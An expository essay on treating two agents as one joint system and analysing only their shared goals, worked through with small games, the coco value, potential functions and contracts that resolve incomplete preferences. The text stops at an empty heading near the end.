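# Treating two agents as one system and analysing only the goals they share

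## What it means to treat two agents as one

We can describe two people carrying a table up a flight of stairs as two agents or as one. In the two-agent description, the person in front guesses when the person behind will lift, the person behind guesses what the person in front is guessing, and each would rather the other took the heavy end. The one-agent description treats them as a single mover with four hands and one aim, which is to get the table upstairs undamaged. This second description is, strictly speaking, false, but it is much shorter and usually gives the right answer about whether the table will reach the top.

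Economists, game theorists and AI researchers use the one-mover description to predict what two agents will do and to plan what they should do. An *agent* is anything that chooses among actions and prefers some results to others, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. The method has two steps. *Merging* replaces the two agents with a *joint system*, one imagined decision-maker that chooses both agents' actions, so on the stairs neither mover has to guess what the other will do. *Restricting* limits the analysis to the goals the agents share and drops those on which they conflict, such as who takes the heavy end.

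### Either step without the other

People often take the two steps together, but they don't have to. Suppose a foreman directs both carriers. The foreman has merged them, since one mind now picks every movement, but may still care who gets the heavy end and make them swap at the landing. The foreman is still weighing the conflict between them. Anyone who trains a group of artificial agents is in the same position. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists several measures of success that a trainer might pick, including the sum of all the agents' rewards and the reward of the worst-off agent. Both measures count interests on which the agents clash.

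It is just as easy to analyse only the goals that agents share without treating the agents as one system. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, a standard textbook, describe two drivers heading towards each other in a country without traffic rules. Each must decide alone whether to keep left or right, so they can crash even though their goals don't conflict. Shoham and Leyton-Brown also argue that separate agents can be useful even when a central designer has given them all one goal and they look like mere "end sensors and effectors" for the designer's plan, because central control is sometimes impossible or wasteful. In a network of office sensors, for example, each unit measures the temperature near itself, has little power and bandwidth, and can communicate only with its neighbours, so it makes its own decisions towards the common goal.

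Merging two agents into one system and restricting the analysis to their shared goals fail in different ways. When merging is the mistake, the agents fail to coordinate even though they want the same thing, and better communication may help. When restricting is the mistake, one agent abandons the plan because it does better by leaving. Better communication will not necessarily prevent this, since the agents already understand each other perfectly.

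### The basic terms

A *payoff* is a number that measures how much an agent likes an outcome. Where chance plays a part, the agent tries to maximise its expected payoff, the average weighted by probability. Payoffs have no natural unit. Multiplying all of one agent's payoffs by 1,000 doesn't change that agent's preferences, but, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out, it can change which outcome has the highest total for the pair. Adding two agents' payoffs therefore requires an extra assumption about how their scales compare.

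A *joint action* is a pair of actions, one for each agent, taken at the same step. For example, the front carrier steps up while the rear carrier lifts. A *joint policy* is a rule that says what each agent does in every situation it can meet, including reaching the landing or dropping a corner. If the interaction has a single step and the agents observe nothing beforehand, choosing a joint policy means choosing a joint action or a lottery over joint actions.

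An agent deciding alone in a fixed environment can look for its best action. When the environment contains another agent who is also choosing, there may be no best action, because what is best depends on what the other does. Game theorists therefore look for stable pairs of choices. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither agent would gain by changing only its own. If we treat the two agents as one, there is only one decision-maker, so it makes sense again to look for the best joint action.

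*Common knowledge* is stronger than knowledge both agents happen to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the case of students who each know that their instructor will be late, while each thinks that nobody else knows. The fact becomes common knowledge once a student announces it aloud, because everyone then knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

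Game theorists also sort interactions by how the agents' payoffs are related. In a *common-payoff game*, both agents receive the same payoff from every outcome. In a *zero-sum game*, the two payoffs in every outcome sum to zero, so one agent gains exactly what the other loses. In a *mixed-motive game*, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that two agents who want the same prize have opposed interests if only one can win it. Such a situation is easily mistaken for a common-payoff game. The same work observes that designers can give different AI systems precisely the same goal more easily than anyone could do so with people.

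Analysing only shared goals leaves something out when the agents' goals also conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) reports that in one well-known taxonomy of simple games, the vast majority involve either pure common interest or mixed motives, and pure conflict is rare. This is a count of possible games and doesn't measure how often people and machines actually get into each kind. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) holds that most real-world interactions are mixed-motive, and that the fully cooperative setting is an easy case that avoids much harder problems. If that is right, an analyst who considers only shared goals is usually leaving out a real conflict, and has to ask whether it matters for the question at hand.

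### Four small games

Four games with two options per player are enough to show most of what can go right and wrong. The *row player* picks an option, and the *column player* does the same without seeing the row player's choice. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| Game (first option / second option) | Both choose the first | Both choose the second | Row first, column second | Row second, column first |
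|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo (High / Low) | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Stag Hunt (Stag / Hare) | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes (row's favourite film / column's favourite film) | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (Cooperate / Defect) | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |

Hi-Lo is a common-payoff game. Both agents want to match, and both would rather match on High.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer catching the stag, which gives each of them 4. It is not a common-payoff game, because a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0 while the other gets 3 for a hare. Going for the stag has a higher expected payoff than hunting hare only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to do the same, since 4 × 0.75 = 3.

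In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple would much rather see a film together than apart, but they disagree about which film. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, scoring 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, though both agents prefer mutual cooperation.

### What the method saves

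The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a couple who lose each other in a department store with no agreed meeting place. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Robert and Liz each choose one of four floors. Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there. She will go there only if she expects him to, so he must also consider what she expects him to do, then what she thinks he expects her to do, and so on without end. Common knowledge that both will go to the second floor would settle the matter, but the reasoning so far doesn't produce it. A joint system avoids this regress because it sends both bodies to the same floor, and it can pick any floor since none is better than another.

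Hi-Lo has three equilibria. In one, both agents choose High. In another, both choose Low, since an agent who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. In the third, each chooses High with probability 1/3 and Low with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of only 2/3 each. Almost anyone can see that both should choose High, but the definition of equilibrium does not single out that outcome, so an analyst who treats the agents as two decision-makers needs a further argument. A joint system simply compares the payoffs of the four combinations of choices (2, 1, 0 and 0) and picks the combination with the highest.

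The remaining saving is that the analyst doesn't have to model bargaining, mostly because the analysis is restricted to shared goals. In the Battle of the Sexes, suppose that the agents decide separately and settle into the equilibrium in which each randomises. Each then picks its own favourite film with probability 3/5, so they end up at the same film 48% of the time. Each expects a payoff of 1.2, which is less than the 2 that either would get by giving way. Merging the agents into one system rules out mismatches, but if that system adds up the payoffs, both films score 5 and the tie remains. Restricting the analysis to the shared goal of being at the same film makes it unnecessary to break the tie, because either film meets that goal. The analyst can then predict that the couple will be together, but not which film they will see.

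### What it assumes in exchange

When we merge two agents, we assume that something can make both of them follow one plan. A foreman can do this, as can a program that controls two robot arms, but Robert and Liz have nobody to do it. The joint system can also pick a floor at random and send both agents there. Robert and Liz can't do this while they are separated, because they have no coin toss that both can see.

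Someone who treats two agents as one can also assume, less visibly, that the agents learn things together. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes show in *On Acting Together* what goes wrong when they do not. Two drivers form a convoy in which A leads and B follows until B knows the way home. Both intend this, and each knows that the other does. Then A realises that he does not know where B lives. He drops the goal because it has become impossible, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. A false belief can have the same effect. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on.

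Levesque and colleagues first try to define the pair's commitment by treating the two as a single agent. They take their definition of one agent's commitment, which lasts until the agent believes the goal is achieved or impossible, and replace the agent's belief with the pair's mutual belief. The definition fails when one member privately learns that the goal is achieved or impossible. That member must give up the goal, but the commitment was supposed to last until both believed, and knew that they both believed, that it was over. A single agent knows enough to stop as soon as it discovers that a goal is hopeless, but a pair may not, because the other member may still be unaware. Levesque and colleagues therefore add a duty for whoever privately finds out that the goal is achieved or impossible to make this known to the other. Under this duty, B signals before turning off. The pair then behaves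 more like one agent, but it has to communicate in a way that a single agent would never need to.

The usual models of teams also require agreement about the world. In *Team Decision Theory*, Mahajan and Yüksel count decision-makers as a team only if they have a common goal and agree on the available actions and the probabilities. Two people carrying a table who both want it upstairs are not a team in this sense if only one of them is sure that it will not fit round the corner.

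Restricting the analysis to shared goals relies on a different assumption, that the conflict left out will not change what the agents do. This assumption fails badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A joint system that maximises the sum of the payoffs chooses mutual cooperation, for a total of 6. That is correct advice for someone who controls both agents, but it is a wrong prediction for two self-interested agents who meet once, because each raises its payoff by 2 by defecting against a cooperator. Milder conflicts are more common. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* mentions team players who want to win but also want to score the goals themselves. Although these players share the goal of winning, they cannot count on each other to pass.

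More information never harms agents who share one goal. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, points to several results in which it harms agents whose goals differ. An analyst who ignores the conflict between two rivals and recommends that they share everything they know could therefore be giving harmful advice.

### Where the method comes from

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner built a theory on the restriction to shared goals. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) presented the team as a first step towards analysing organisations, chosen because it was a particularly simple form of one. As Ui describes it, people in an organisation control different actions, act on different information and have different goals. The theory in Marschak and Radner's 1972 book keeps the first two differences but gives everyone a common goal. In Ui's account,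 this common goal is a technical requirement that makes the mathematics tractable, and does not imply that colleagues really want the same thing. Radner (2018) places the theory between the study of one person deciding under uncertainty and game theory.

The economist Groves observed in a 1973 paper on incentives in teams that employees far down a hierarchy might well pursue aims quite different from the organisation's, particularly where its leaders cannot monitor them.

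AI researchers came to the subject through planning and conversation. Alongside the work on convoys, Grosz and Kraus (1996) developed a model called SharedPlans in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*. In their main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner together. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make the dessert jointly. They must agree on how to make the dessert, but neither needs the details of the other's dish. They must also avoid clashes, such as both wanting the same pan at the same time, and each must intend that the other succeed. Grosz and Kraus conclude that a collaborative plan is more than a pair of individual plans. It also differs from a single agent's plan, because each person's knowledge stays partial throughout.

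Philosophers have asked what acting together is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a case from John Searle in which people scattered about a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. In a second version, the same people make the same movements as dancers in a performance. Only the dancers act together, but a model with one decision-maker and the aim "everyone to the shelter" would fit both scenes. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that two agents form a unit, and claims that some groups have minds of their own need a stricter test.

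In Michael Bratman's example, two people each intend that they paint a house together, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. An analysis restricted to their shared goals would keep "paint the house" but drop the colour, leaving too little detail for anyone to start painting. Bratman therefore requires each person to intend that their detailed plans fit together.

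David Velleman raised a difficulty for merging two agents into one. A person can intend only what they think is up to them to decide, and neither person alone decides what the two do together. The merged system can therefore decide on a whole plan when each real agent can decide only its own half. Velleman proposed that each person intend the joint activity on condition that the other does too. Critics replied that two people with such conditional intentions might still settle nothing, since it is just as reasonable for both to hold back. Other philosophers and economists turned to *team reasoning*, in which each agent asks "what should we do?" and then does its own part of the answer.

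## Separating the shared goals from the conflicting ones

To analyse only the goals two agents share, an analyst first has to identify them. The simplest way is to list what each agent wants and keep whatever is on both lists. If the payoffs are numerical, the analyst can instead average the two agents' payoffs, or look for a single function that rises whenever either agent gains by changing its own action. These methods can disagree badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff is highest when both agents cooperate, but the single function is highest when both defect.

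### Comparing lists of goals

Suppose two flatmates list what they want from their heating. Both want a warm flat and low bills, so those are their shared goals. One also wants a quiet boiler, and the other wants room for a bicycle in the boiler cupboard. Even if they set those extra goals aside, warmth costs money, and one flatmate may be happy to pay £40 a month for two extra degrees while the other would rather wear a jumper. They can therefore disagree over the shared goals alone, because the lists leave out how much each of them cares about each goal.

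Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, put numbers on the overlap and tested what happens when agents attend only to it. They used active inference, a theory on which an agent perceives and acts so as to narrow the gap between what it believes about its situation and what it would like to believe. In their model, an agent's desires are

shared goals + (1 − γ) × private goals,

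where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent gives its private goals full weight, and at γ = 1 it pursues only the shared ones. The agent applies the same formula to its partner, so an agent that drops its private goals also assumes that its partner has dropped theirs. Kaufmann and colleagues concede that this takes "a leap of faith".

Kaufmann and colleagues placed two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Both agents wanted one shared target, and each wanted a target of its own just as much. Neither agent knew where it was on the ring. At each step it received a one-bit chemical signal, from which it could slowly infer its position, and it could move by one cell or stay put. One agent had a very good sensor (0.99, the maximum) and the other had a very poor one (0.05). In some runs the agent with the poor sensor could also learn about its own position by watching where its partner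 went, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. They ran each of the four combinations (with or without theory of mind, and with γ at 0 or 1) 180 times from random starting positions.

With neither ability, the strong agent reached a target faster than the weak one, and neither agent favoured the shared target. Theory of mind made the weak agent faster but did not improve the pair's collective score, since both agents still went to their private targets about half the time. Setting γ to 1 without theory of mind improved the collective score, but the weak agent took longer to reach its goal than with theory of mind alone. It now had only one target to look for but still had little idea where that target was. The pair did best with both abilities.

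The improvement in the collective score is fairly predictable, because the score measures how closely the agents gather round their food source, and agents who stop wandering off to private targets should score better. The weak agent's result is more interesting. Analysing only shared goals is attractive partly because nobody has to model what the other agent is thinking, but the weak agent still needed to do this even though the agents no longer had any conflicting goals.

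Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that aligning goals can hurt. If the agents already share all their targets, there are no private ones to remove, and alignment can make the desired positions sharper and harder to find. The agents in their simulations are told from the start which goals they share, whereas an analyst usually has to find this out.

### Averaging the payoffs

Payoffs record how much each agent cares, so they avoid the flatmates' problem. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any two-player game into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. If A stands for the first agent's payoffs and B for the second's, then

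(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The first bracket on the right is the *team component*, which gives both agents the average of their payoffs. The second is the *conflict component*, in which one agent gains half the difference between their payoffs and the other loses the same amount. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) shows that this is the only way to split the payoffs into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game.

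Kalai and Kalai illustrate the split with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each morning, each vendor takes a cart either to the airport, where there are 80 customers, or to the beach, where there are 200. If they choose the same place, they divide its customers equally. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1.

| First vendor, second vendor | Profits | Team component | Conflict component |
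|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

When each vendor chooses for itself, both go to the beach, because each earns more there whatever the other does. They make $300 and $100, a total of $400. The team component is highest when the first vendor takes the beach and the second takes the airport, which raises the total to $680. The first vendor gets the beach because it has the better margin and the beach has the larger crowd.

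But the second vendor makes only $80 at the airport, $20 less than at the beach. An analyst who kept only the team component would see each vendor receiving $340 and miss this loss. The first vendor can make up for it by paying the second between $20 and $300, which leaves both at least as well off as when they shared the beach. The team component gives no reason to prefer one payment in that range to another.

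Kalai and Kalai use the conflict component to settle the payment. They treat it as a game in its own right, in which each vendor tries to do as well as possible relative to the other. The first vendor does better at the beach whatever the second does, and the second then limits the damage by going to the beach too, so the first vendor comes out 100 ahead and the second 100 behind. Adding this to the 340 that each receives in the team component gives

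(440, 240) = (340, 340) + (100, −100).

The first vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays the second $160 to reach these amounts. The team component therefore determines where the carts go, and the conflict component determines how the vendors divide the money.

This division of labour depends on the payment. Suppose the vendors can make binding agreements but cannot pay each other. If they start from the $300 and $100 they earn when both work at the beach, John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two agents' gains, is to toss a coin each day for the beach. They then average $420 and $140. Another standard solution maximises the smaller of the two gains. Under it, the second vendor gets the beach two days in three, and they average $360 and $160. The totals, $560 and $520, are well below $680 because the vendors can share the gains only by sometimes giving the second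 vendor the beach, which lowers their combined earnings. Without payments, an analyst therefore cannot choose the plan first and divide the gains later.

### The coco value and the role of threats

The pair of payoffs (440, 240) is the game's *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive value. To calculate it, we take the highest payoff in the team component and add what each agent can guarantee itself in the conflict component. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that it is the only solution that meets six conditions:

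- The agents' values add up to the most that the pair can earn.
- Adding a constant to one agent's payoffs in every outcome adds the same constant to its value.
- An agent cannot gain by losing one of its actions.
- An agent that does better than the other in every outcome ends up with at least as much.
- Removing an action that merely duplicates a mixture of other actions changes nothing.
- An agent cannot gain by losing information.

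The proof is easier to follow when neither agent has private information. We can shift the payoffs by constants so that the coco value is (0, 0). The first agent then has a strategy that guarantees it at least as much as the second agent. Next, we give the second agent an extra option that pays both agents 0. This cannot lower the second agent's value, by the third condition, and the two values must still add up to 0, by the first, so the first agent's value cannot rise. We then force the first agent to use its guaranteed strategy, which cannot raise its value either, by the third and fifth conditions. In the resulting game, the first agent does at least as well as the second in every outcome, and the pair can still earn a total of 0, so the first agent's value must be at least 0. Since neither change raised that value, it was also at least 0 in the original game. The same argument applies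 to the second agent, and the two values add up to 0, so both must be exactly 0.

The conditions are reasonable for an arbitrator, but the third is a poor guide to what agents will do without one. In ordinary strategic play, an extra option can easily hurt the agent who has it. The third condition also means that an agent can benefit from an option it would never want to use. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives an example in which the first agent can go ahead with a project or block it. If it goes ahead, the second agent chooses between payoffs of (1, 5) and (2, 4). If it blocks the project, both get 0.

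Going ahead is better for the first agent whatever the second does, so the equilibrium is (1, 5). The pair can earn at most 6, and the first agent can eliminate the second's lead by blocking, so the coco value splits the 6 equally, giving (3, 3). The threat to block therefore raises the first agent's payoff from 1 to 3, even though that agent would lose by carrying it out. If blocking carries a penalty of 1 for the first agent when the second has chosen its preferred version of the project, the threat weakens and the value becomes (2.5, 3.5). An analyst who drops the conflict component also leaves out such threats.

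The difference between the two components is clearer when one agent has private information. In another version of the vendors' game, there are 40 customers at the airport, and the beach has 200 on sunny days and none on cloudy days. Sun and cloud are equally likely, and only the first vendor knows the forecast. The first vendor makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2. For the team component, Kalai and Kalai assume that the first vendor honestly shares the forecast. The pair can then earn $440 on sunny days and $80 on cloudy ones, an average of $260, or $130 each. In the conflict component, the first vendor keeps the forecast secret but still loses $15 to the second. The coco value is therefore (115, 145). Kalai and Kalai treat the vendors as one mind only to work out what the pair can earn, not how to divide it. They also show that the vendors would agree to this arrangement, but only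 if both can check the weather afterwards.

The coco value requires binding agreements, side payments and agents who care about their average winnings but not about risk. Kalai and Kalai do not offer it as a description of what people do. It is a sensible way for two firms with a contract to divide a profit, but it may be of little use to two strangers who will never meet again.

### Why the units matter

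The vendors measure their payoffs in dollars, so it is natural to add them. Most payoffs have no such common unit. Suppose the second vendor is poor and each dollar matters four times as much to that vendor as to the first. Multiplying the second vendor's payoffs by 4 changes the best joint action:

| First vendor, second vendor | Total in dollars | Total with the second vendor's payoffs × 4 |
|---|---|---|
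| Airport, airport | 160 | 280 |
| Airport, beach | 440 | 1,040 |
| Beach, airport | 680 | 920 |
| Beach, beach | 400 | 700 |

The second vendor now gets the beach. The two arrangements tie when the multiplier is 3, and above that the carts swap places.

Rescaling one player's payoffs can change the supposedly shared goal even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If we double the column player's payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth a total of 3 + 6 = 9. The outcome in which the row player cooperates and the column player defects is worth 0 + 10 = 10, so the goal is now for the column player to exploit the row player.

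Kalai and Kalai avoid the problem by assuming *transferable utility*, which means the agents can transfer payoff to each other one for one. If one agent gives the other a dollar, and each values it as a dollar, their scales are already comparable. The payoff need not be money. Kohlberg and Neyman suggest imagining a single prize that every agent wants and treating each agent's chance of winning it as its payoff, since agents can transfer chances too.

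If the agents have nothing to exchange, the analyst has to decide how much each agent's payoffs count. The analyst can choose explicit weights and add the payoffs, or use the unanimity rule, under which an outcome counts as better only if both agents prefer it.

### Looking for a potential function

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley instead used a *potential function*, which assigns one number to each joint action. Whenever one agent alone changes its action, that number changes by exactly as much as the agent's own payoff. If a game has a potential function, both agents behave as though they were trying to increase the same quantity, whether or not they know about it.

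In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can set the potential of mutual cooperation to 0. An agent who switches to defection raises its payoff from 3 to 5, so outcomes with one defector have a potential of 2. If the other agent then defects as well, its payoff rises from 0 to 1, so mutual defection has a potential of 3. The potential is therefore highest at mutual defection, even though both agents prefer mutual cooperation.

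Here are the team component and the potential for the four games introduced earlier. Adding a constant to a potential makes no difference, so its values can be compared only within a game.

| Game | Measure | Both choose the first | Both choose the second | Row first, column second | Row second, column first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | Team component | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Potential | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
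| Stag Hunt | Team component | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| | Potential | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Team component | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Potential | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Team component | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| | Potential | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In Hi-Lo the agents' payoffs are identical, so the two measures agree. In the Battle of the Sexes both measures score the two films equally, so neither helps the couple choose.

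The Stag Hunt is a more worrying case than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt. The team component is highest when both hunters go for the stag. The potential is highest when both settle for hares, because a hunter who abandons the stag hunt loses only 1, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 3.

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, explain why potentials are useful for prediction. A game with a potential has the same equilibria as a common-payoff game in which both agents receive the potential as their payoff. In at least one of these equilibria, neither agent randomises, because the potential must reach its highest value somewhere, and neither agent can gain by moving away from that point alone. Agents who take turns to improve their own payoffs will eventually reach an equilibrium,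 since every improvement raises the potential and it cannot rise for ever. These equilibria are not necessarily good for the agents.

Many games have no potential function. Hwang and Rey-Bellet give Monderer and Shapley's test for two-player games, which goes round four outcomes, changing one agent's action at a time, and adds up the gains of whichever agent moves. If a potential exists, the gains must sum to zero, because the potential returns to its starting value. The vendors' game fails this test. Starting with both at the airport, the first vendor gains 480 by moving to the beach, the second gains 20 by following, the first loses 60 by going back, and the second loses 160 by going back, for a total gain of 280.

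The problem is again partly one of units. If we multiply the second vendor's payoffs by 3, the changes become 480, 60, −60 and −480, which add up to zero. The potential is then 0 with both vendors at the airport, 480 with one in each place and 540 with both at the beach. Monderer and Shapley also defined a weighted version of the potential that allows each agent its own scale, so differences in scale are usually only a minor problem for an analyst. The potential is still highest with both carts on the beach, where the vendors would end up anyway and where $280 a day is wasted.

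### Payoffs that do not affect anyone's choice

The team component and the potential differ because part of an agent's payoff may depend only on what the other agent does. Candogan and colleagues call this the *nonstrategic* part. An agent can't change it, so it doesn't affect what the agent chooses, but it can greatly affect the agent's payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 3 or 5, an average of 4. An agent whose partner defects gets 0 or 1, an average of 0.5. These averages are the nonstrategic part. Subtracting them leaves −1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting when the partner cooperates, and −0.5 and 0.5 when the partner defects. Cooperation is attractive to the pair only because each agent gains an average of 3.5 when the other cooperates. This gain lies entirely in the nonstrategic part, so the potential leaves it out, but the team component includes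 it.

Someone who controls both agents should therefore keep the nonstrategic part, because the joint system can secure the real benefit it represents. Someone predicting how two self-interested agents will choose separately can ignore it. The choice can matter greatly, because Candogan and colleagues prove that changing only the nonstrategic part of a game can make the outcomes that the agents could not improve on without making one of them worse off coincide exactly with the equilibria in which neither agent randomises.

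They also give a version of the Battle of the Sexes in which the row player receives an extra 1 whenever the column player chooses the row player's favourite film. This gives neither player a new reason to choose differently, and the potential does not change. But the team component rises from 2.5 to 3 for the row player's favourite and stays at 2.5 for the other film. An analyst using this average would conclude that the couple now have a shared reason to see the row player's favourite.

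The conflict component can be just as misleading. In another of their examples, each agent gets 1 from one of its actions and −1 from the other, whatever the other agent does, like two strangers in different cities deciding whether to take an umbrella. Neither can help or harm the other, but if only one takes an umbrella, the conflict component is (1, −1), because it measures how unequally the two agents do, not whether their interests conflict.

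Hwang and Rey-Bellet go further and split payoffs into four parts: the nonstrategic part, a part in which each agent prefers one of its own actions, a common-interest part and a zero-sum part. Whether the Prisoner's Dilemma contains any conflict depends on which split we use. Hwang and Rey-Bellet's zero-sum part is 0 everywhere, while Kalai and Kalai's conflict component is 2.5 whenever exactly one agent defects.

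Suppose we raise the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2, so that an agent always gains 2 by defecting. This game has the same incentives as a common-payoff game in which both agents get 2 for every defector, and as a zero-sum game in which each defector takes 2 from the other agent. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that any two-player game has the same incentives as both a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game if each agent's gain from switching actions does not depend on what the other does. An analyst who saw only the agents' choices in such a game could not tell whether their interests were identical or opposed.

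When a game has no potential, Candogan and colleagues find the closest game that has one and prove a limit on the error from using it as a substitute. If no payoff changes by more than some amount, then at any equilibrium of the substitute game, no agent could gain more than twice that amount in the real game by switching actions. For the vendors, the closest game with a potential changes every payoff by $35, so the limit is $70. The substitute game's only equilibrium has the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport, which is also the best joint action. In the real game, the second vendor would gain $20 by leaving the airport, within the limit, so both carts end up on the beach.

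## Choosing one objective when two agents partly disagree

A joint system needs one objective, but the two agents it replaces may rank the outcomes differently. Unless the agents can pay each other, the modeller must either leave outcomes unranked where the agents disagree or decide how much weight to give each agent's preferences.

### The unanimity rule

Under the unanimity rule, one outcome is better for the pair than another only if both agents prefer it. The rule uses only each agent's ranking, so the modeller never has to compare one agent's payoffs with the other's. Rescaling the second hot-dog vendor's profits therefore doesn't change which outcomes count as better for the pair.

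The drawback is that the rule leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. The vendors' four outcomes make six pairs. Both vendors earn least when both carts go to the airport, so the rule ranks that outcome below the other three. It doesn't rank the remaining three pairs, because in each pair the outcome that pays one vendor more pays the other less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it ranks only one of the six pairs, putting mutual cooperation above mutual defection.

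Outcomes that are unranked are not the same as outcomes that are tied. If the vendors, as a pair, were indifferent about who gets the beach, an extra dollar for each of them under one arrangement would make them prefer it. It doesn't, because a dollar doesn't make up for the $360 or $120 that one of them would lose.

The rule settles slightly more cases if plans can include lotteries. Both vendors would rather toss a coin for sole use of the beach than share it, even though none of the other three outcomes is better for both of them than sharing. Economists call a plan *Pareto optimal* if no other plan would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Sharing the beach is therefore not Pareto optimal once coin tosses count as plans.

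### A committee with vetoes

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives an example in which two people, John and David, have to choose one pizza together.

| Topping | John's payoff | David's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But of the three toppings, John likes anchovy least and David likes it most, so the unanimity rule does not rank anchovy against the other two. No single list of scores can reproduce this. Unranked toppings would need equal scores, so mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same score as anchovy, and therefore the same score as each other, even though both people prefer pepperoni.

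A ranking with gaps like these is *incomplete*. Wentworth had argued some years earlier that an agent with an incomplete ranking need not be irrational or vulnerable to being talked into a series of bad trades, and that any consistent system with incomplete preferences behaves like a committee whose members each have a veto.

To see why, we can draw an arrow from each option to every option that the system prefers to it. If no chain of arrows leads back to its start, the preferences are consistent, and we can write out several complete rankings that all respect the arrows. Where the system has no preference between two options, one ranking puts the first higher and another puts the second higher. We then give each ranking to a committee member, who vetoes any swap to an option lower in their ranking. The committee, which in John and David's case has two members, will accept exactly the swaps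 that the original system would accept.

This argument did not cover uncertainty, but *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows a similar result for that case. Under suitable axioms, a set of probability and payoff pairs represents the incomplete preferences, much as if each committee member had their own beliefs as well as their own tastes.

### How a contract can fill the gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind. He and Lorell argue that John and David can do better than their vetoes allow, and that by doing so they will become a system with a complete ranking of its options.

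In the model, John and David hold one pizza and get a few random chances to swap it for another. They swap only if both prefer the new one. If they hold mushroom, John vetoes anchovy. If they hold anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. These vetoes over anchovy can leave them with mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni.

In a simplified version, John and David can make only one swap. They have a 20% chance of holding mushroom, which they can swap for anchovy, and an 80% chance of holding anchovy, which they can swap for pepperoni. Before they know which they will hold, they consider a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

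This is a bad deal for David, who would give up anchovy four times as often as he gained it. So when they sign, they draw a random number that binds David to his promise with probability 1/4. Since 80% × 1/4 = 20%, the pair now loses anchovy as often as it gains it.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
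| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| John gives up his, David does with probability 1/4 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Overall, the randomised contract replaces a 20% chance of mushroom with a 20% chance of pepperoni and changes nothing else. Both agents gain, and they would still gain if we rescaled either one's payoffs, so the contract, like the unanimity rule, needs no common unit for their payoffs.

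Wentworth and Lorell claim that the same trick works whenever the system prefers one option to another and cannot rank some third option against either. If no such trio exists, we can sort the options into ranked groups, treat those within a group as equal, and give every option a score. They conclude that agents who keep signing contracts until no more are worth signing will end up acting like a single agent with one objective.

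Even if two agents can be merged, the modeller still doesn't know which objective they will end up with. In the one-swap version, once John has given up his veto, any probability between 1/8 and 1/2 for David's promise leaves both at least as well off as before. John does best at 1/2 and David at 1/8. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this leaves a bargaining problem, which the modeller had hoped to avoid.

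### What the contract assumes

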